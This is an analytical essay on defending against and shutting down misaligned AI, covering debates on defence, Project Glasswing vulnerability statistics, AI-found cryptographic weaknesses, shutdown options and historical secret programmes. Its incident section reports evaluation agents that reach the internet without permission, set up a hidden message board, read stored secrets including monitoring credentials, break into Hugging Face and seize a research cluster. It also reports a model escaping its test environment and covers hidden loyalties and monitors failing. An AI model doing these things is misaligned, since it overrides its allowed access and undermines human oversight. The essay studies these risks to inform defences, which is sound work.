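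Finnveden thought the analogy underestimated the staff's power. A few non-profits can't make OpenAI change course, but the government and most of civil society acting together probably could, and a company has at least that much power over its own AI. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defences and distrusted the AI. He had imagined leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees. Davidson doubted that a company would go to this much trouble, or that it would help much if it did.

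Davidson also thought defenders could tolerate a six-month lag, because a takeover would need years of construction. Buterin similarly says that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps and sensors. But in Kokotajlo's scenario, people help to build the factories and robots because they trust the AI. Slow construction gives defenders time only if someone becomes suspicious before it is finished.

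A six-month lead also matters more when AI is improving faster, as Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours. If capabilities double every six months, a developer six months behind has half the leader's capability. If AI research speeds up so that capabilities double every month, the same delay leaves that developer with a sixty-fourth. Buterin wasn't sure competitors would stay close to each other in capability.

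### Armour or police?

Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", meaning he prefers protecting targets to hunting attackers. Hunting every attacker requires universal surveillance under a single dominant power, and a misaligned AI that captured the surveillance system could use it against everyone. Defences that people control locally have no central point of control for it to capture.

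Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better when it is available, but he argues that countries deal with murder by catching murderers because making everyone wear body armour isn't feasible. He thinks the same applies to superintelligence. A weaker misaligned system might be tolerable, but in his view the most powerful AI at any given time has to be aligned. He would pursue this through international regulation of AGI development, which he thinks could work even if attack generally beats defence.

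Kokotajlo and Buterin partly agree. Kokotajlo accepts that hostility to open-source AI could become riskier, that building one dominant aligned AI isn't the only way forward, and that slower progress would leave more room for defence. Buterin wants to slow the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and doesn't think open-source developers should speed up frontier progress. He argues that defence is unrealistic mainly when one developer gets far ahead, which Kokotajlo expects to happen.

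Their remaining disagreement is about timing. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, and predicted that he would get stuck explaining who builds the tools that protect decision-makers from persuasion. In his view, nobody could build them before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. Defenders could try to avoid this problem by building the tools now, using AI systems too weak to sabotage them cleverly. That looks feasible for repairing software, which 2026 models can already do, but much less so for resisting a superhuman persuader, because none exists to test the tools against.

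### Protection at the point of harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend a similar policy without expecting superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that the main defences against AI should be where the harm would occur. Email filters and secure browsers stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, so they would also stop a misaligned AI's. Stronger cybersecurity and better protection of critical infrastructure would also help defend against a misaligned AI.

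Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. One of their reasons is that organisations make a system prove itself on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before it controlled a factory. This works well for a system that fails openly, but a deceptive system would behave well on the minor tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" that better detection tools can handle. AuditBench's poor results on the best-hidden behaviours give some reason to doubt this.

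Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. They think it is impractical and creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that one worm could infect a large share of them, and a flaw in an AI model that everyone used could do similar damage. They propose resilience instead, and sort its measures into four groups:

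1. protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
2. building knowledge and expertise, including inside government
3. defences that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers
4. competition, open model releases and wide access to AI for defenders

They admit that the fourth group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still pursue that group cautiously and be ready to change course, but this would come too late for models already released with open weights.

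The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, after which estimates of what AI can't do will no longer hold. If so, most of the resilience programme would still be useful, but as preparation for the early part of the loop.

### The adaptation buffer

Defences also need time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time available an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming, or when a frontier model first has it, and ends when the capability becomes widely available. Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly after someone first reaches it. A task that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming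 computer a couple of years later. Permanent restrictions would therefore have to cover ever more people and machines. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Toner would lengthen the buffer by having developers delay open releases and researchers get better at forecasting which dangerous abilities are coming. Governments and companies would use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help power companies and others improve their security. She warns that the buffer might still be too short, especially if several threats arrive together.

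She says her argument isn't about AI takeover. People have long adapted to criminals using dangerous tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

Another reason follows from her definition. A criminal who relies on open weights gets a new capability several months after the frontier developer does, so defenders have those months to prepare. A misaligned frontier model has the capability from the first day, so the buffer is zero unless someone anticipated it. If the developer uses the model only internally, outside defenders may not even know the capability exists.

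### Project Glasswing

Cybersecurity is the best test so far of whether defenders can use an adaptation buffer. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners used their early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software. Six outside security firms check some of the possible flaws the models find and write reports for the people who maintain each program. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes at their request.

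Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's early figures. Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones on the same dashboard.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

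The share of reports that had been patched doubled, but the number of unpatched reports tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers released one patch for every six or seven new reports. A patch protects nobody until people install it, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts even fewer fixes, only 217 among 37,966 findings. Both the 217 and the 629 are correct, but they measure different things, as *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix. Dividing by 37,966 is also unfair to maintainers, since most of those findings are candidates that nobody has yet reported to them.

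Neither count includes flaws that Glasswing partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* says that a Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Large firms with their own security staff have probably benefited most.

Much of the delay comes from checking. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 reports to maintainers by this route. It says it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the confirmed flaws. Sending unchecked findings moves this work to maintainers, many of them volunteers. When VulnCheck looked, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports and decided that 19 of those 25 were not vulnerabilities.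 Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about much of this. Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was withholding the details. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding listed in its ledger, so that people can later check that nobody has altered the finding. But outsiders can't learn about the flaw from the fingerprint. They have to wait for Anthropic to publish the details, and publishing them early would help attackers.

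In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them. The November figures suggest that repairs are where help is needed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing "important but insufficient". They want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, and blame slow policymaking for its absence.

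### More flaws found, more flaws exploited

Most of the search for software flaws seems to have happened outside Glasswing, Anthropic's own programme. Organisations worldwide had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase, but by 9 November it could trace only 442 of the year's flaws, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Partners may have reported others under their own names.

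Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and Clubic reports that this share has stayed steady, so AI hasn't led to an attack on every flaw discovered. But twice as many flaws have been recorded as a year ago, so the same share means twice as many exploited flaws, and security teams have more real attacks to deal with. Some of those flaws would have existed, and attackers might have used them, even if nobody had recorded them.

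Attackers have exploited two (0.45%) of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. At the general rate, they would have exploited about six. The difference could be chance, and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. VulnCheck takes the low figure as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it is also consistent with defenders repairing the flaws first.

On 16 November, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would shorten the usual buffer between reporting a flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change applies to reports from January 2027, with exceptions for software that can't be repaired so quickly. The 90-day period was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw within months, but when one model can find a flaw,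 another is now increasingly likely to find it too. VulnCheck's figures fit this explanation, since duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November.

A shorter disclosure deadline encourages maintainers to hurry and lets users protect themselves sooner. But if a maintainer already can't keep up, attackers may read about the flaw before a patch exists.

### Would this stop a misaligned model?

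Glasswing and the surge in flaws are evidence about attacks and misuse by people. No one has tested these defences against a misaligned system that was seriously trying to take control. Some of the protection would still work against such a system, because a patch blocks an intruder whatever its motives. Better-secured systems would have kept out the agents that broke into Hugging Face, even though those agents intended no crime.

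Patching software does not stop an AI from misusing access that people willingly give it, as the company and the government do in Kokotajlo's scenario. Today's agents also have passwords and permission to change code. A misaligned model with such access could do great damage without exploiting any software flaw.

Defenders also can't be sure that a model reports every flaw it finds. A misaligned model could accurately describe 95 flaws and withhold five for its own use. This is a smaller version of the sabotage problem that Davidson and Kokotajlo discussed, but the remedy suggested in that discussion is more practical here because other developers' models can search the same code.

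For example, suppose Claude finds 80 flaws in a program and a rival model finds 60, 48 of which Claude also found. The 12 that Claude missed could easily reflect an ordinary difference in ability, but if 11 of them were in the part of the program that checks passwords, someone should investigate. The growing number of duplicates suggests that models now overlap enough for such comparisons to be useful. A single project would have only its own models to compare.

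### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first. They haven't named the algorithms or published their methods, and they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Anthropic's *Security* page also lists a joint statement, dated 2 December, on the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

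The National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up that move. After an American briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was real and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

This is an unusually pure example of an adaptation buffer. Only the companies and a few governments know the details of the weaknesses, but everyone else can still prepare by switching to the new American post-quantum standards, which the companies say aren't affected. A bank can do this without knowing which part of its old cryptography is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, and organisations with older equipment will probably take much longer.

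Nobody can say how long the weaknesses will stay secret. Two companies found weaknesses at about the same time, so a third might do so soon, though the two haven't said whether they found the same ones. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' statement announced tighter access and new safeguards but no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

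Outsiders can't check the withheld findings, but they could check a separate set of results about lattice cryptography, on which some of the new standards rest, because Anthropic published those papers on 30 November. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the work didn't break the standards, though it expected the new attack to improve.

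As with Glasswing, the immediate worry is that a person or a state will exploit the weaknesses. But the weaknesses also matter for misalignment, because cryptography protects the passwords, software updates and records that people would rely on to contain an AI. Keeping the weaknesses secret does not protect against the models that found them. If one of those models were misaligned, it would have had the information before the government did, and every organisation still using the old algorithms would be vulnerable to it.

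## Once misalignment is found, who can stop the system, and will they?

Patches, filters and rival models may limit the damage from a misaligned system, but eventually somebody has to switch it off. Whether anyone can do so depends mainly on where the system is running, and whether they will depends on who gives the orders and what those people would lose by stopping it.

### Where the system is running

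A hosted model is fairly easy to withdraw. The developer controls the machines, so it can switch every customer back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. That only works if the earlier version lacks the fault. A flaw introduced early in training could be in several versions, and then the developer would have to take the service down or leave a flawed model running.

Shutting down an internal model disappoints no customers, and only the developer's own staff have to act. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model involved and removed its researchers' access to the model (OpenAI, 2026). But what a model's agents leave behind can remain after the run ends. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a different internal model found access keys left by earlier agents and used them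 to make itself an administrator.

Nobody can recall open weights once people have copied them. A hosting platform can take a model down, which makes it harder to find but doesn't remove copies already on other machines. Platforms don't always take models down, either. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosted many others with their safety filters removed, more than 6,500 in July. Those models are a misuse problem, because people altered them on purpose, but a developer trying to withdraw a misaligned open model would also have to deal with many modified copies. Each user could still switch off their own copy if they heard the warning and believed it.

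The worst case is a system that has copied itself onto machines its developer doesn't control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, it calls for immediate investment in resilience to limit what an AI could attack. A misaligned model that has been openly released doesn't need to escape, because people have already copied it onto machines outside the developer's control.

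### Countering a system that has spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND considers three options the United States could use alone, at short notice and worldwide, against a rogue AI that threatened humanity or the government's survival. He rates none of them highly.

The most drastic way to stop a misaligned system is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, and the buildings that house large computing facilities probably shield the computers fairly well. The pulse might damage the power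 grid more than the AI. Unless other nuclear states had agreed to the plan beforehand, the explosions would look to them exactly like a first strike.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate, but it would not remove the AI from any machine. People would then have to find the copies without using the internet. Vermeer thinks the easiest target is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But many name lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections looks even harder, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables.

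The third option is to release a second, narrow AI that would either occupy the computing capacity the rogue system needs or find and delete that system. This is more targeted than the other two, but it is speculative, and the second AI might also get out of control.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and thinks they would probably be better wherever authorities can identify specific targets. So it matters a great deal whether people act while the system still runs in a few known places. That favours a single project with one isolated data centre, provided the people there notice the problem and act early.

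In a separate RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found little preparation for acting early. They reported that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing loss of control, no consensus on its best warning signs, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They recommended defined escalation procedures, regular exercises and protection for whistleblowers. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI gained significant control over resources before anyone detected it.

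### Seven weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI ran into this problem a year later. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI had connected it to its own models, but OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' summary of the company's technical report give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
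|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages through an unauthorised board and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | Used the board to move through the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue |
| 4 to 8 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed |
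| 8 July | Rebuilt the message board and got back online | No recorded response |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | After a new alert, OpenAI investigated and began stopping evaluation runs |

The decision to begin stopping the runs came about seven weeks after the first observations and more than three weeks after the on-call decision. This delay didn't require anyone to act in bad faith. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen an agent using the board in May. They treated the episode as a security fault, and repairing the service cleared the board but left the agents that had made it unchanged.

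The delay gave the agents time to obtain credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which were among the 956 stored secrets they read inside the company. Those credentials might have let them interfere with their own supervision. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to attempts to pass a cybersecurity test, but a system trying to avoid shutdown would have had more reason to use the credentials to interfere.

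OpenAI had also protected its internal evaluations less than its public products. In later tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The company's monitoring of models' written reasoning didn't cover the evaluations. OpenAI believes its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably generous, because the company has improved its monitoring knowing what happened. The monitor also depends on models writing down what they intend, which the most advanced internal models reportedly don't always do.

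Hugging Face moved faster, but its defenders had trouble getting help from the best models. When they asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, ran it on its own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This is good evidence for wide access, since a company relying entirely on closed models would have been slower to understand the attack.

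Hugging Face couldn't stop the agent at its source. Its chief executive said afterwards that the company had suspected a frontier AI provider because the agent was so sophisticated (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). But this suspicion gave the company no way to shut down anyone's evaluation.

### Stopping a run and fixing the cause

Ending the evaluation did not remove whatever caused the models' behaviour. OpenAI found that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their proper tools failed, and that some had received rewards for doing so. A new model trained in the same way could easily learn the same behaviour.

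METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents. They would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Meanwhile, the developer either keeps training paused or continues without knowing the cause.

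OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. A month later, it announced that it would pause training of its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards and alignment. A spokesperson said this was neither the first such pause nor likely to be the last (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*).

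On 27 June, staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. Under the company's new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Hastings-Woodhouse's duty officer works on the same principle, so a safeguard designed for a state project turned out to suit a private company too.

A company could probably employ enough people to review severe alerts. Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most aren't known to have done any harm. As a rough check, suppose 20,000 severe alerts arrive over 90 days, or about 222 a day. At half an hour each, five people on duty around the clock could handle them.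 If there were nine false alarms for every real alert, the company would need about 46 people on duty, which it could still afford. The company would find it much harder to resist raising the threshold for a severe alert after the first few dozen unnecessary pauses.

Other companies besides OpenAI have this problem. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic also reported that in experiments where Opus 5.5 could complete its task only by escaping its sealed test environment, it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs.

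### Would a single project stop sooner?

A single project would have a clear chain of command, and one order could halt every frontier run in the country. But OpenAI also had a chain of command in June. It lacked a shared understanding of what its teams had seen, and merging several companies into one much larger organisation wouldn't obviously help.

Outside pressure on a state project would be weaker. Hugging Face published its account of the attack without asking OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general later subpoenaed the company, and other states told it to preserve documents. A state project could classify the whole episode, so that the victim never learned who had attacked it, and Kokotajlo expects its leaders to treat anyone who spoke out as a traitor. Private companies have their own reasons to ignore warnings. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI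 and Anthropic told Axios they feared executives would put profit before safety, and that several thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. But these employees could tell a journalist about their concerns without revealing a state secret.

The concentration of power that worries Hadshar and Davidson would also leave fewer people able to force a halt. The project would have no domestic competitors, and if it kept its best systems to itself, journalists, courts and universities would have much weaker tools for checking its claims. The government would be a poor substitute for them because its close involvement in the project would leave it badly placed to judge whether the project should stop. Forethought points out that a government has limited attention, and only one President, so it can get much closer to one project than to five.

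Good rules could offset some of this. The project's founders might forbid it from lobbying, buying political advertising or investing in the media, and require it to publish its risk analyses. But Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make a project obey such rules once it became extremely powerful.

A more general version of this worry doesn't assume that anyone starts out with bad intentions. People and organisations behave well partly because they depend on others who have similar power and can refuse to cooperate. A project that no longer needs anybody's cooperation loses that restraint and becomes attractive to people who want power for its own sake. Two or three independent projects would restore some of the restraint, though they could still collude.

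### Hidden loyalties

Concentrated power matters directly to misalignment if someone gives a model a hidden loyalty, meaning that it secretly serves one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. A few senior engineers might do this without their colleagues or the government knowing. Everyone else would then face a misaligned model that has human help.

Hadshar and Davidson think a single project could probably hide such a loyalty more easily, because fewer independent people would have the expertise to expose it. The experiments on hidden behaviours partly support this view. In AuditBench, investigators often missed behaviours that researchers had trained models to conceal, even though they were sincerely trying to find them. In a compromised project, the people who planted the loyalty might choose the auditors or limit what they could see.

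A hidden loyalty also makes the system harder to stop. If a model is misaligned in the ordinary way, everyone at the developer should want to shut it down once they are convinced of the danger. But when the model has a hidden loyalty, someone with influence over the shutdown wants it to keep running, and the model has a reason to protect that person's position.

Human staff might refuse to cooperate, but a project that has automated most of its work has fewer of them. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, warns about governments using AI systems that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to pursue political opponents. The essay opposes training models to refuse such orders, because a model in a classified setting sees too little of the world to know whether it is helping a power grab, and because people should not let an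 AI decide when to leak state secrets. It argues instead for giving strong AI to the bodies that oversee the government, the press and the public. An AI monitor could read far more classified material than any human inspector, because its operators could erase its memory afterwards.

That proposal relies on monitors not joining the systems they watch. The essay argues that today's models fail in limited ways connected with their assigned task, so a model assigned to monitor others shouldn't start helping them misbehave. The Hugging Face agents fit this description in one respect, since they were trying to cheat on their own test. But OpenAI also found that agents adopted one another's goals, and that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and worked for the group. Others refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. An overseer would therefore be wise to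 use monitors from a different developer and keep them from exchanging messages with the agents they watch.

### Several developers and no common off switch

With several developers, there may be no one with the authority to stop them all. In the week that OpenAI paused its most advanced training, Anthropic published the safety documentation for a new model. This broke no rule, because no rule restricted one company's work when another paused.

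This matters much more if the companies' models share a flaw. Suppose each of five companies would act on a serious warning 80% of the time. If only one company's model is misaligned, the chance that the company stops it is 80%. If all five models have the same flaw and the companies decide independently, the chance that all five are stopped is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A single project whose leaders acted on warnings half the time would have a 50% chance of stopping its model, which is worse than the first case but better than the second.

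Real companies would influence each other. If one halted publicly, the rest would have reason to think the danger is serious, and their staff, customers and insurers would start asking questions. But a rival could also use the halt to take the lead. If the pressure to follow were so strong that all five always made the same decision, the 33% would rise to 80%. The law could have a similar effect by giving one official the power to order all of them to stop.

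### Legal power to halt a model

American officials had no general power to stop a misaligned system in December 2026. The September accord was voluntary, and neither the draft SAFE AI Act nor the other bills that would create that power had passed.

If Congress does pass such a law, its effect will depend heavily on how it defines "deployment". The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release and was still in testing when it got out of control. A law that applies only when a company offers a model to customers would not have covered it. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union and found that most could be read to cover internal use, but a company's lawyers could dispute that reading. The SAFE AI Act's plan to put government evaluators inside the companies might have been more useful than any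 definition, because evaluators at OpenAI could have heard about the message board in May.

Anthropic circulated a weaker bill in Congress, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The alert of 27 June would not have come close to meeting that standard. It concerned suspicious traffic on an internal network, and the people on duty at OpenAI didn't think it justified stopping even one evaluation. By the time the government could show that a catastrophe was imminent, the system might already be on other people's machines.

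But a low standard would make it easier for an administration to punish a company it disliked. A reasonable compromise would be to let officials order a halt of a few days on modest evidence and leave anything longer to a court. This would resemble the duty officer's power in the first hour under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, and it could have stopped the OpenAI evaluations in June if an official had known about them.

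It is hard to say whether any of these powers would work in practice. RAND researchers surveyed 24 American experts on legal measures against AI catastrophes because the measures' effectiveness was still uncertain (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*).

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

No American law or merger can stop a Chinese model. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details.

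China has recognised the problem, at least on paper. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention.

A channel would mainly help prevent a mistake about who is attacking, though it wouldn't give either government the power to halt the other's systems. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might reasonably assume that Washington had sent them. With a prompt message, Washington could prevent retaliation and tell the bank what it was dealing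 with. The same channel could carry the warnings that Vermeer thinks any drastic countermeasure would require.

Both governments would have to be willing to admit that they or their companies had lost control of a system, which would be especially awkward if the system came from a secret state project. They would also have to know that this had happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, but the company didn't connect the attack to its own models until 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, all Washington could have told Beijing for those nine days was that it wasn't responsible, which would have been only partly true.

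## What do past secret programmes and openly inspected technologies show?

No state has yet run a frontier AI project, so evidence about how a government would handle a dangerous fault in one has to come from other technologies. We can't calculate failure rates from past programmes, because the record leaves out any programme that hid all its accidents. But a few well-documented cases show who noticed a problem, how soon, and what they did about it.

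### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk fell ill with anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies thought a military microbiology facility there had accidentally released spores, which suggested that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty against biological weapons.

Someone inside seems to have known the truth very early. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian side of the Soviet biological weapons programme, told Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system and that the mistake was discovered shortly afterwards. His account is probably second-hand, since the facility belonged to the military. If it is right, the authorities lied about an accident that had been detected quickly. Common antibiotics readily cure anthrax if doctors catch it early enough, as Dawn points out, so an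 honest warning might well have saved lives.

Outsiders also struggled to establish what had happened. The American agencies had the right explanation, but their evidence was mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson doubted it. According to the National Security Archive, his doubts grew when an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk said he had seen nothing extraordinary there. The professor spoke fluent Russian, but he was in the city on a fellowship and had no reason to look for an epidemic. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* reports that as late as 1988, a Soviet scientist was showing Americans autopsy records and photographs to defend the official account.

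Boris Yeltsin, the local party chief in 1979, acknowledged in 1992, when he was Russia's president, that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson and colleagues then proved it in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). They found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

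Meselson's team made this case without any evidence from inside the facility. Most of the evidence they used had existed since 1979, but independent investigators could not collect it until the Soviet Union had collapsed. The National Interest's *Forget Coronavirus for a Sec* reports that some Russian officials still blame contaminated meat.

In Sverdlovsk, the Soviet state caused the deaths and also ran the hospitals and the press. An American AI project couldn't suppress outside evidence as thoroughly, because a victim like Hugging Face could still publish its own records.

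### The Manhattan Project

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs had to consider whether one might ignite the air or the oceans. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes an interview in which Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking that slavery under the Nazis would be better than taking that chance. Edward Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski, whose calculations showed that ignition was practically impossible. Hans Bethe, also a physicist on the project, said in a 1991 interview quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314 that this work "put the question really at rest". Three project scientists summarised the calculations in a report in 1946, the year after the first test.

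This is a success for a small security-cleared team. Its members thought of the worst possible outcome, took it seriously and got the right answer without outside help. But the case is weaker evidence than it looks, because if they had been wrong, nobody would have survived to study it. The question also suited them, since known physics could answer it before anyone built a bomb.

Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, expects an AGI project to have arguments with equally high stakes but "fewer calculations and more speculation". He points out that SpaceX's new rockets still blow up even though the company has detailed simulations, well-understood laws of nature and decades of measurements. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training.

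The Manhattan Project is less encouraging about stopping. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, but the project continued and tested its first bomb in July. That month, 70 scientists signed a petition asking the government to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and asking President Truman to make the decision personally. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. The war with Japan gave the government a reason to continue, which weakens the example, but it still suggests that a project founded to win a race may not stop just because the original rival has dropped out.

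As Kokotajlo says, the Manhattan Project's secrecy worked better against Congress than against the Soviet Union. It took away much of Congress's chance to ask questions, but the Soviet Union still tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after the Americans. Spies probably shortened the American lead. Supporters of a single AI project hope to use a similar lead to work on safety.

### The navy's reactors

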